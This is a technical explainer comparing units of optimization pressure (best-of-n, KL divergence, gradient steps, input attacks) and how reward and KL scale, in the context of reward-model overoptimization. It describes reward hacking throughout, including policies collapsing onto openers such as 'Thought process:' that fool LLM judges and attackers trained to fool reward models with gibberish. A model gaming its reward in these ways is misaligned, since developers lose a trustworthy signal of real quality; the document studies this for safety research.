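# Common units for optimization pressure: comparing input perturbations, best-of-n selection, KL divergence and gradient steps

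## What is being measured, and what would a common unit have to do?

Developers of language models usually cannot write down what makes an answer good, so they optimize a substitute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers use its scores to train the language model. The scores match human judgment on most ordinary answers but not on some unusual ones, and searching for high scores tends to find those unusual answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

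The word "search" covers different procedures. A program can edit a single answer until its score rises, pick the best of many answers, or change the weights (the numerical parameters) of the model that writes them. Researchers say all three put "optimization pressure" on the score, but each has its own unit of strength, and there is no agreed way to convert between these units.

A language model's policy is the probability distribution it assigns over all possible responses to each prompt. The initial policy is the policy before optimization. Proxy reward is the score that the search optimizes, and gold reward represents what people really want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured both in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,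 on its judgments. Gold reward rose at first and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising. That later stage is called overoptimization. An exploit is a single output that the proxy scores far above its gold reward.

### One flaw and four searches

Suppose a reward model scores answers to mathematics questions from 0 to 10, and gives a 10 only when the whole answer is "Thought process:". That answer has a gold reward of 0, and the initial policy produces it once in 1,000 tries.

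Although the numbers are invented, the flaw is real. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found it when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and consisted of openers such as "Solution", which the judging model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding. The researchers then gave ten fixed inputs (openers, punctuation marks and blanks) directly to a range of judges. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted a bare "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29% of the time and Claude 4 less than 1%. Single inputs were therefore enough to confirm a flaw that a search over weights had exposed.

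The baseline for the invented example is random sampling, which draws answers from the initial policy and ignores their scores. It takes 1,000 draws on average to find the exploit.

Best-of-n draws n answers from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which is the exploit whenever the n answers include it. The chance that they include it is about 1% with n = 10 and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, with n = 1,000.

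Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Once the exploit has appeared and received its score of 10, it appears more often, and each appearance raises its probability again. After enough updates, the policy may produce it half the time, or every time.

A gradient search on the input raises the score without changing any weights. It computes how the score would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent an answer inside the reward model, adjusts those numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeats. This is harder with text than with images, because the result has to be turned back into whole tokens, and most of the evidence concerns images. The search usually has a perturbation budget, which limits the size of the total change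 as measured by some vector norm. A common budget for images is 4/255, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 4 on a scale of 255. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites a leading defense of the time whose accuracy on the ImageNet photographs fell from 74% to 43% under attacks within that budget.

A "random" baseline is undefined until we specify the distribution it is drawn from. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. The attacker's gibberish scored +43.78 on average, while GPT-5's answers averaged +17.48. Strings of 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly at random averaged −3.42, and none outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Gibberish alone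 therefore does not fool this reward model, and it took optimization to find gibberish that does.

### Surprisal and KL divergence

The surprisal of an output is minus the logarithm of its probability under the initial policy. For the exploit, this is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (about 10 bits with base-2 logarithms).

Surprisal belongs to one output. KL divergence belongs to a whole policy, and is the average log-ratio of new to initial probability over the new policy's outputs:

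KL(new ‖ initial) = Σ new(y) × ln [ new(y) / initial(y) ]

Sort all answers into two kinds, the exploit and everything else, and let training raise the exploit's probability from 0.001 to 0.5. The exploit's density ratio (how many times likelier it has become) is 500. For everything else the ratio is 0.5/0.999, or about 0.5005. Then

KL = 0.5 × ln 500 + 0.5 × ln 0.5005 ≈ 3.11 − 0.35 = 2.76 nats, or just under 4 bits.

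This is the full figure only if training left the relative odds among the other answers unchanged; any change in them adds to the KL. If the policy gives the exploit every time, the KL equals the exploit's surprisal, 6.9 nats. A post by OpenAI on the mathematics of Goodhart's law gives the general rule that if the new policy is equivalent to sampling from the old one until a sample lands in a chosen set, the KL is minus the log of that set's probability under the old policy. Best-of-n has its own formula for converting n into nats.

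The order of the two policies matters. Averaging over the initial policy's outputs instead gives 0.69 nats for the same change. The common term "KL distance" is therefore loose, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The direction used here grows large when the new policy puts substantial probability on outputs the initial policy almost never produced, which is where one would look for exploits.

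Whole-response and per-token KL are also easy to confuse. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the KL for whole responses is also a sum over tokens. Training code, however, often uses a per-token figure. In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the standard objective that Zhang and colleagues print applies the KL penalty to each token and then divides by the length of the response. An average of 0.02 nats per token is 6 nats over a 300-token answer and 60 nats over a 3,000-token one. Best-of-n selects whole responses, so its KL is always a whole-response figure, and a comparison with a per-token figure can be wrong by a factor of hundreds. No fixed factor corrects this, because response length can change during training, as in the collapse Zhao and colleagues saw, where the answers shrank while the policy was moving.

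### Effort, distance and result

People use the phrase "optimization pressure" for at least three different quantities. A forum writer called mesaoptimizer warned about one of the resulting confusions, which is treating a loose idea of pressure as if it were the actual process of gradient updates.

Effort means the samples, gradient steps, reward-model queries and compute that the search uses. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, lists the typical budgets, which differ in kind: compute and data for training weights, samples per input for selection, and tokens or edits for rewriting a prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the strength of the KL penalty and the n of best-of-n as two "optimization-strength knobs" that reweight the same initial policy. That description is fair, but matching a given penalty to a value of n requires working out what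 each does to the policy.

Effort can also be wasted completely. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a published defense for image classifiers where following the gradient that should have increased the classifier's error made it more accurate. The speaker changed one character in the attack to reverse the direction of its steps. With almost no difference in effort, the attack then reduced accuracy from 92% on clean images to 5%.

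Distance is how far the searched object has moved, measured in KL for a policy and in some norm for an edited input. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a similar measure, the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, expressed in bits. If outcomes are weighted by the initial policy's probabilities and ranked by proxy reward, the exploit comes to about 10 bits, regardless of how it was found. Yudkowsky deliberately left out effort, because a problem that is hard for one searcher can be trivial for another. A later comment under the essay makes the same distinction, using "power" for what the outcome shows and "effort", or pressure, for how much work the search took.

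Measures of this type need a default distribution, which describes what would have happened without the optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asks whether optimization could have a universal scale, as information has bits. It takes the default as given, and one reader objected that finding the right default is the entire problem. The objection has less force than usual for a trained language model, because the initial policy already assigns probabilities to outputs. An attack on an image, however, starts with only the original image and a norm, which don't determine how probable the altered image was.

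The result is the change in rewards. If every ordinary answer in the running example earns 6 on both scales, then raising the exploit's share from 0.001 to 0.5 raises average proxy reward from about 6 to 8 and lowers average gold reward from about 6 to 3. The distance for this shift is 2.76 nats. The effort could be fifty updates or five thousand, depending on the learning rate and luck.

The result also needs two numbers. Wahi separates the gap between proxy and gold from a fall in gold. A reward model that adds 2 points to every answer has a gap but does no harm, since it ranks answers exactly as before, so the informative figure is how much the gap has grown since the search began. The gap can also grow without any fall in gold. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for written rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge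 favored, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

### Why the comparison matters

Much of the evidence that learned scorers are fragile comes from attacks on inputs, but much of the worry is about trained policies. The FAR.AI essay links the two. As of 2023, its writers knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. The essay extends this concern to reward models, because training rewards the policy for whatever fools them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) likewise allows that the policy is "in some sense" an adversary of its reward model. But the FAR.AI essay also concedes that in practice the adversary may be only stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure, which it calls relatively stupid.

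A decent reply to the worry is that a reward model has to be reliable only on the answers the current policy gives, not on every possible input, and that fresh human feedback can repair it as the policy changes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin et al., 2025) offers some evidence for this. An attacker trained specifically to find bad answers with high scores succeeded against three leading reward models, but policies that had merely over-optimized a reward model often still wrote good answers, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

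The two sides disagree about how hard ordinary training searches. One holds that it searches hard enough to reach the flaws that attackers find, and the other holds that it mostly doesn't. But if a gradient attack stays within 4/255 and a training run ends at 10 nats, we can't tell from those figures alone which is the stronger search.

### Three tests

A common unit would have to be defined both when the search edits inputs to a fixed scorer and when it trains weights. The n in best-of-n doesn't qualify, because a gradient attack on a single answer draws no pool of candidates. A pixel norm doesn't either, because it measures changes to an input image, not to weights.

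A common unit would also have to mean that different methods produce the same amount of exploitation at the same value. The comparison has to hold the reward model and the starting point fixed, since no unit could make a robust reward model and a brittle one fail at the same value. Even then, this requirement is demanding, and only experiments can show whether a unit meets it. OpenAI warns in its post that "not all nats are equal" between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, even though those two methods already share a unit.

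Finally, a common unit must be measurable before the damage shows. This rules out the loss of gold reward, which would otherwise be an easy choice because it exists in both settings and matches across methods by definition. In real training, gold reward is hard to obtain or missing, which is why a proxy is used. Computing KL requires only the probabilities that two policies assign to sampled responses, and proxy reward is tracked throughout the run, so both at least meet this condition.

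## How many nats or bits does best-of-n selection apply?

Unlike the other searches, best-of-n has a short formula that converts its effort setting, n, into a KL divergence. The derivation is easiest to follow if we start with a cruder kind of selection, which draws answers until one lands in a chosen set.

### Counting selection in bits

Suppose the set has probability p under the initial policy. Discarding everything outside it multiplies the probability of every answer inside it by 1/p. The log-ratio is then ln(1/p) for every answer the new policy can give, so its average, the KL divergence, is also ln(1/p). This is why the rule in OpenAI's post gives the KL as −ln p. Keeping the better half of all answers gives a KL of 1 bit, keeping the best quarter gives 2 bits, and keeping the best thousandth gives about 10.

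The bits in *Measuring Optimization Power* don't measure effort, but with blind resampling they determine the expected number of draws. Hitting a set of probability p takes 1/p draws on average, so 10 bits takes about 1,000 draws. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analyzes redrawing until the score passes a threshold, and shows how to estimate the KL of this method without knowing p. If the first acceptable answer arrives on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL in nats.

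### From n to nats

In best-of-n, an answer wins if it scores higher than the other n − 1 draws, so the threshold it must beat varies randomly from one set of draws to the next.

The derivation starts by replacing each proxy score with its quantile u, the share of the initial policy's answers that score lower. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this step to avoid working with the space of all possible texts. The quantiles of answers drawn from the initial policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and best-of-n still picks the same answer because it depends only on how the scores rank.

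The winner's quantile is below u only if all n draws are below u, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's density, n uⁿ⁻¹. The initial policy's density is 1 everywhere, so n uⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio. KL is the average of its logarithm over winners:

KL = average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u

The average of ln u over winners is ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln u du from 0 to 1, which equals −1/n. Therefore

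KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This KL is between distributions of score quantiles, but it is the same for whole responses. Selection depends only on the score, so the density ratio of a response equals the ratio at its quantile. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states the result this way.

| n | KL in nats | KL in bits | log₂ n | Fixed cutoff with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
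| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 2.00 | top 53% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 6.00 | top 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 9.97 | top 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 15.87 | top 0.0045% |

Best-of-n selection applies ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, measured as KL divergence from the original answer distribution. Keeping exactly the top 1/n of answers would apply ln n nats, or log₂ n bits. Best-of-n applies less because sometimes none of the n draws falls in the top 1/n, which has about a 37% chance of happening for large n. The difference of (n − 1)/n nats approaches 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, as n grows. For large n, best-of-n therefore has about the same KL divergence as keeping the top 2.7/n of answers.

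Yudkowsky's measure gives a third figure. Each winner's score is the negative logarithm of the share of answers at least as good, and the average over winners is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n nats. For n = 1,000 that is 10.8 bits, against 8.5 bits of KL divergence, so "bits of optimization" can differ by more than 2 bits for the same procedure, depending on the definition. Even a single random draw, with no selection, scores 1.44 bits on average, because some draws are good by chance.

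The last column of the table also shows that methods with equal KL can need different numbers of draws. A cutoff at the top 4.2% has the same KL as best-of-64 but needs only about 24 draws on average. By the formulas of Beirami and colleagues, best-of-64 has a small advantage in how often its answers outscore a fresh draw from the initial policy, up to 98.5% of the time (n/(n + 1)) against 97.9% for the cutoff. They conclude that best-of-n is better per nat, while resampling is better at raising reward for a given amount of compute.

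Those win rates come from the proxy's own scores. OpenAI tried best-of-64 on a question-answering system that browses the web, and *WebGPT* (2021) reports that people preferred the selected answers to the same model's single answers 68% of the time. So 3.2 nats of selection helped, but much less than the proxy scores alone would suggest.

### Ties and short lists of answers

The derivation assumed that scores vary continuously, so no two draws tie. But language models produce discrete texts, and the same text can come up twice. Many papers, including Gao, Schulman and Hilton's, still used the formula as an exact value. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.

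Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. As n grows, the probability that best-of-n returns the better answer approaches 1, and the KL divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising. The better answer occupies the whole upper half of the quantile range, and the formula counts selection within that half even though this doesn't change the output.

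Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a more general proof. It starts with n random draws from an exponential distribution, for which the KL divergence between the largest draw and a single draw is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. It then converts the draws into scores and the scores into answers. These conversions can merge distinct cases but can't increase the KL divergence (the data processing inequality), so the formula is an upper bound for best-of-n. The proof also covers different answers with the same score, which are common in practice but which Beirami and colleagues ruled out by assumption. For example, if a pass/fail grader accepts 30% of answers and ties are broken at random, best-of-n applies at most ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, however large n is.

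The running example also has ties if every ordinary answer scores 6. The exploit has probability 0.001, so best-of-693 returns it half the time. The KL for that change was 2.76 nats, but the formula gives 5.5. As n grows, the probability of returning the exploit approaches 1 and the KL approaches the exploit's surprisal, 6.9 nats. The formula's value keeps growing and is already 10 nats at n = 60,000.

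The size of the error depends on how likely the individual responses are. If none has a probability above δ and no two share a score, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For n = 64 and a δ of one in a million, that is a negligible 0.008 nats. Long answers usually have probabilities far below one in a million, but short factual answers don't. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at an n of only about 20. The formula is never too low, so plots that use it overstate the KL of best-of-n and understate what best-of-n achieves per nat.

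### The n-fold ceiling

The density ratio n uⁿ⁻¹ has a maximum of n, at u = 1, so best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by at most n. This bound also holds with ties, because best-of-n can only return an answer it has drawn. An answer with initial probability p is among n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np.

An exploit with the highest score reaches this limit, because best-of-n selects it whenever it appears among the samples. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses such a case in a proof, with one safe answer and one rare unsafe answer. A flawed safety score lets the unsafe answer through, and the reward model scores it higher than the safe one. In the running example, the exploit's share rises from 9.5% at n = 100 to 95% at about n = 3,000. The exploit goes from rare to near-certain around n = 1/p.

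Best-of-n also has a softer version, which picks among the n candidates at random but favors high scores. Its KL still can't exceed ln n, because the answer must still be one of the n draws. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives an estimator for this KL that also stays between 0 and ln n. For soft selection, n sets only the maximum strength, and a second parameter determines how much of it the search uses. In tests on robot-control models with 75 candidates, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found no single setting of this parameter that was best on both of its performance measures for every type of scoring error.

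The ceiling limits what a best-of-n test can detect. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) considers two scorers that behave identically except on the top fraction δ of answers. Under best-of-n, their average gold rewards can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the reward range. If the flaw is in the top 1 in 10,000 answers, the maximum difference is 0.6% of the range at n = 64 and 63% at n = 10,000. Finding no problem at n = 64 is therefore weak evidence about larger n, and the paper advises against extending a rising curve beyond the number of samples tested.

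The KL formula also doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy. Gui and colleagues had a model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, then used reward models to select from this fixed pool. When one reward model was given both the question and the answer, the accuracy of its selections peaked at n = 64, with no statistically supported decline afterwards. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The formula gives the same KL for both cases at every n, but accuracy peaked at about 3.2 nats with the question and 0.64 nats without it.

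That failure is fairly artificial, as nobody would deploy a reward model that isn't given the question. Gui and colleagues found that declines were rare on public data from several domains and occurred only in code generation. However, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that an imperfect reward model can make best-of-n worse once n passes a critical threshold. That threshold depends on the reward model's error and on how well the initial policy covers good answers, so it can't be determined from n alone.

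### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed building the ceiling into the design of an AI system. The system, which Taylor called a quantilizer, would pick at random from the top fraction q of actions rather than take the one with the highest score. The proxy ranks the actions, and the fraction is measured under some trusted distribution, such as the actions a human might take.

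MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the guarantee that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so the average of any non-negative cost can grow by a factor of at most 1/q. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the costs are.

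The same argument works for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer both have a worst-case factor of 100, but best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats and the quantilizer has 4.6. The safety guarantee depends on the largest density ratio, while KL averages the log-ratios, and the quantilizer raises the probability of every action it keeps by the full factor. This also gives the quantilizer a higher average proxy quantile, 0.995 against 0.990, and Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same cost limit gets a better expected score. Other divergences, such as chi-squared and Rényi, give large ratios more weight than KL does.

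In the running example, the exploit loses 6 points of gold reward and has probability 0.001, so the initial policy loses 0.006 points on average. At n = 100, the guarantee limits the average loss to 0.6 points, close to the actual loss of 0.57. At n = 1,000, the limit is 6 points, which is the loss from giving the exploit every time, so the guarantee gives no protection. It helps only against harms that the trusted distribution already makes rare compared with 1/n. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the limits on how much likelier each action can become multiply across choices, so two independent choices with a limit of 10 each allow a particular pair of actions to become 100 times likelier.

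*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on how much value the proxy could miss. If the only known limit is on how much harm it could miss, either plain imitation of the trusted behavior or full optimization has the better guarantee. Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks: a car on a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed it in all three, and quantilizers got more true reward than those agents. Compared with imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited set of demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

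With ordinary best-of-n, drawing more samples also raises the limit on how many times more likely selection can make an answer than it was under the initial policy. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, separate this limit from the number of samples with a variant that penalizes making an answer more than a chosen M times as likely, however many samples are drawn. If the reward model is accurate enough on pairwise comparisons of typical answers, the variant's performance provably doesn't decay as samples are added.

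### The cost of each further nat

KL grows with the logarithm of n, so each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats, and each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before gold reward started to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats and 1.3 billion to reach 20. Selecting block by block while the model writes the answer requires fewer samples. Beirami and colleagues report similar trade-offs between reward and KL with n roughly ten times smaller.

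Drawing ten times as many samples adds only 2.3 nats, though, and some exploits require far more. A string of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000 given those before it, has a surprisal of 138 nats, and best-of-n would need about 10⁶⁰ draws to find it. As Wahi notes, selection can return only what the initial policy produces, and in practice only what it produces within the available number of draws. Testing a reward model with best-of-n therefore can't uncover flaws that only such strings trigger, whereas an attacker who edits the input directly doesn't need the policy to produce them.

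## Why does reward rise with the square root of KL divergence?

With best-of-n, each further nat of KL takes more samples than the last and adds less reward. Reinforcement learning has similar diminishing returns. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) plotted proxy reward against the square root of KL during training and got a roughly straight line. On such a line, doubling the gain in reward takes four times the KL.

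### What Bai and colleagues saw

Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic did the runs with language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They split a set of human comparisons in two and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained each policy with a reward model from the first half and used the reward models from the second half as a check. A 1-point difference in score between two answers corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

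Reward plotted against the square root of KL was a roughly straight line for much of training. When policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model, their lines were also roughly parallel. Bai and colleagues conjectured that a run with a small model could therefore help predict how much reward a large one would gain. The KL penalty was too small to explain the shape. It subtracted 0.001 points of reward per nat, and KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the total deduction was usually less than 0.1 points.

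In Gao and colleagues' results, the square-root relationship was only approximate. Their proxy scores eventually grew about linearly in √KL, but the curve bent at low KL, and a straight line fit the best-of-n scores poorly.

### Small changes in the policy

The explanation that Bai and colleagues offer compares how reward and KL respond to a slight change. Average reward is the sum of each answer's probability times its score, so doubling every change in probability doubles the change in reward. KL is zero at the initial policy and positive everywhere else. The initial policy is therefore at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero, and KL starts to grow only with the square of the change:

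KL ≈ ½ × Σ δ(y)² / initial(y)

Here δ(y) is the change in the probability of answer y. Doubling every δ(y) doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL, so the gain is proportional to √KL.

If two equally likely answers score 0 and 1, raising the better answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.05 to the average reward and gives a KL divergence of 0.0050 nats. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 adds twice as much reward and gives a KL divergence of 0.0201 nats.

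The argument assumes that some small change to the initial policy raises the reward. Bai and colleagues see no reason to doubt this, since nobody had optimized that policy for the reward. The most efficient small change shifts probability toward each answer in proportion to how far its score is above average. The reward then rises by the standard deviation of the initial policy's scores times √(2 KL), so some small change will raise it unless all answers score the same.

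Bai and colleagues inferred from the straight lines that most of training stays in the small-change region. An obvious objection is that training makes large changes. At 10 nats, a typical answer from the new policy is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times likelier than it was before.

The two are compatible if the change is spread over many tokens. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) analyzes a simplified language model that chooses each token independently and whose reward is a sum over tokens. The best policy at a given KL makes the same change at every token, and both KL and reward add up along the response. A KL of 10 nats over 100 tokens is only 0.1 nats per token, and if reward rises with the square root of KL at each token, it also does so for the whole response.

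In the runs with split data, though, Bai and colleagues limited responses to 32 tokens, so 10 nats would have meant at least 0.3 nats per token. In the two-answer example, a change from 0.50 to 0.90 produces a KL divergence of about that size. The exact value is 0.37 nats and the quadratic formula predicts 0.32, so the approximation is less accurate at this size but still usable.

### The Gaussian case

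If the initial policy's scores follow a normal distribution, the increase in reward is exactly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, even for large changes. If these scores r have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their density is proportional to exp(−r²/2). We then multiply the probability of every answer by exp(λr), where λ sets the strength of the search, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

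exp(−r²/2) × exp(λr) = exp(λ²/2) × exp(−(r − λ)²/2)

The last factor is a normal curve of the same width, centered on λ instead of 0. Rescaling removes the constant exp(λ²/2), so the only effect is to raise the average reward by λ. The log of the density ratio is λr − λ²/2. Under the new policy r averages λ, so

KL = λ × λ − λ²/2 = λ²/2.

Solving for λ gives a gain of √(2 KL), or σ√(2 KL) if the scores have standard deviation σ instead of 1. The first standard deviation of reward requires 0.5 nats, the second another 1.5 and the third another 2.5. Ten nats give a gain of about 4.5 standard deviations.

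Exponential reweighting gives the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with λ equal to 1 divided by the penalty per nat. Yang and colleagues also prove that no other policy with the same KL has as high an average reward. At the penalty that Bai and colleagues used, λ would be 1,000. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, the optimum would then be 500,000 nats from the initial policy. Their runs stopped at a KL thousands of times smaller, so the length of training, not the penalty, determined how far the policy moved.

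The same case shows why Gao and colleagues treat √KL, not KL, as the distance a policy has moved. Shifting the average from 0 to 1 gives a KL of 0.5 nats, and shifting it from 1 to 2 gives another 0.5 nats, measured from the policy at 1. But the policy at 2 is 2 nats from the original, not 1, so the two steps add up in √KL but not in KL. This matters when developers train in rounds and measure each round's KL from the previous round's policy, since four rounds of 0.5 nats can end 8 nats from the start. Gao and colleagues assume that √KL adds up this way when they estimate the effect of repeated RLHF.

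Like KL, √KL is not a proper distance, because it depends on the order of the two policies. Bai and colleagues mention a possible refinement, a length in Fisher geometry, which belongs with the study of weights.

### A limit for every method

Real scores aren't exactly normal, and real methods don't reweight exactly. Mroueh shows that σ√(2 KL) is still an upper limit on the gain if the initial policy's scores are "sub-Gaussian", which means roughly that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The exact condition is that, for every λ,

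ln( average of exp(λ(r − μ)) ) ≤ λ²σ²/2,

where the average is over the initial policy's answers and μ is their mean reward. For a normal distribution the two sides are equal.

The proof uses the entropy inequality, which follows from the fact that KL is never negative. Compare any new policy with the exponentially reweighted one. The KL between them works out as

KL(new ‖ initial) − λ × gain + ln( average of exp(λ(r − μ)) ),

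and since this can't be below zero,

λ × gain ≤ KL + ln( average of exp(λ(r − μ)) ).

Substituting the sub-Gaussian condition and dividing by λ gives

gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

This holds for every positive λ, so we can pick the one that gives the lowest limit. With 8 nats and σ = 1, λ = 2 gives a limit of 5, λ = 4 gives 4, and λ = 8 gives 5 again. The best choice is always √(2 KL)/σ, and it gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 KL).

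The proof holds however the new policy was produced, so a better algorithm can't beat the limit. Bai and colleagues had guessed that their straight line might be an upper bound. A bound of that shape does exist for sub-Gaussian scores, although a particular run may lie below it. The idea predates RLHF. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) traces the square root to 2016 work by Russo and Zou on the bias that arises when analysts select results after looking at the data.

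σ measures the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt, because the proof treats each prompt separately. Differences between easy and hard prompts don't count. When scores aren't normally distributed, σ can be larger than the standard deviation. In the running example, the exploit scores 10, everything else scores 6, and the initial standard deviation is 0.13 points. Raising the exploit's share to one half gains 2 points at a KL divergence of 2.76 nats, but using the standard deviation as σ would put the limit at only 0.13 × √(2 × 2.76) ≈ 0.3 points. The smallest σ that meets the sub-Gaussian condition is 1.08, which puts the limit at 2.5 points.

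An answer that turns up once in 1,000 tries hardly affects the standard deviation, but a search can make it common. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018) includes a version of the limit that uses the actual variance but adds a term proportional to KL. The standard deviation therefore sets the slope at small KL, and rare high scores can matter more at larger KL. Mroueh's limit gains a similar linear term when the tails are closer to exponential, and there may be no such limit when the tails are even heavier.

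This makes the limit hard to apply. A developer can estimate the standard deviation σ from a few hundred answers, but the sample would probably not include the exploit, which affects the true σ.

### How close best-of-n comes

Best-of-n can be used to check the square-root limit, because both its KL and its expected score are known for normal rewards. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an exact integral for the expected value of the largest of n draws. For n = 1,000, this value is 3.24 standard deviations. The KL is 5.91 nats, so the limit is √(2 × 5.91), or 3.44 standard deviations.

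| n | KL in nats | Expected best score | Limit, √(2 KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 4.47 |

For normally distributed scores, best-of-n achieves 91% of the limit at n = 4 and about 95% at n = 60,000, so it wastes very little KL. Yang and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, best-of-n approaches the optimal policy as responses get longer. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends this to models in which each token depends on earlier ones. In those models, the difference per token between best-of-n and the optimal policy approaches zero as responses get longer, but their distributions over whole responses may still differ.

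Bai and colleagues also noticed that, in earlier work on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues had found similar scaling when they simply selected the highest-scoring samples. This suggested to Bai's group that reinforcement learning might change a policy in much the same way as selection does.

However, methods with nearly equal average scores can produce extreme scores at different rates. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a standard deviation of only 0.35 for the winning scores in best-of-1,000, while exponential reweighting at the same KL leaves it at 1. A score above 5 occurs about 6% of the time under exponential reweighting and 0.03% under best-of-1,000, a difference of about 200 times. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, and exponential reweighting has no such limit. If an exploit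 scores that high, two policies with the same KL and almost the same average proxy reward can differ greatly in how often they produce it.

### Where the KL and the reward go

A method can be inefficient even if its gain is a straight line against √KL. If half of a run's KL always came from changes that don't affect the score, the gain would be σ√KL, a less steep straight line. Gao and colleagues point out that such changes exist. Suppose a policy learns to open every answer with a greeting that the initial policy used 1% of the time, and greetings don't affect the reward model's score. This adds 4.6 nats of KL without raising the score. If the policy also makes an independent, perfectly efficient change that adds 4.5 nats, it gains 3 standard deviations at a total KL of 9.1 nats. The limit at that KL is about 4.3 standard deviations.

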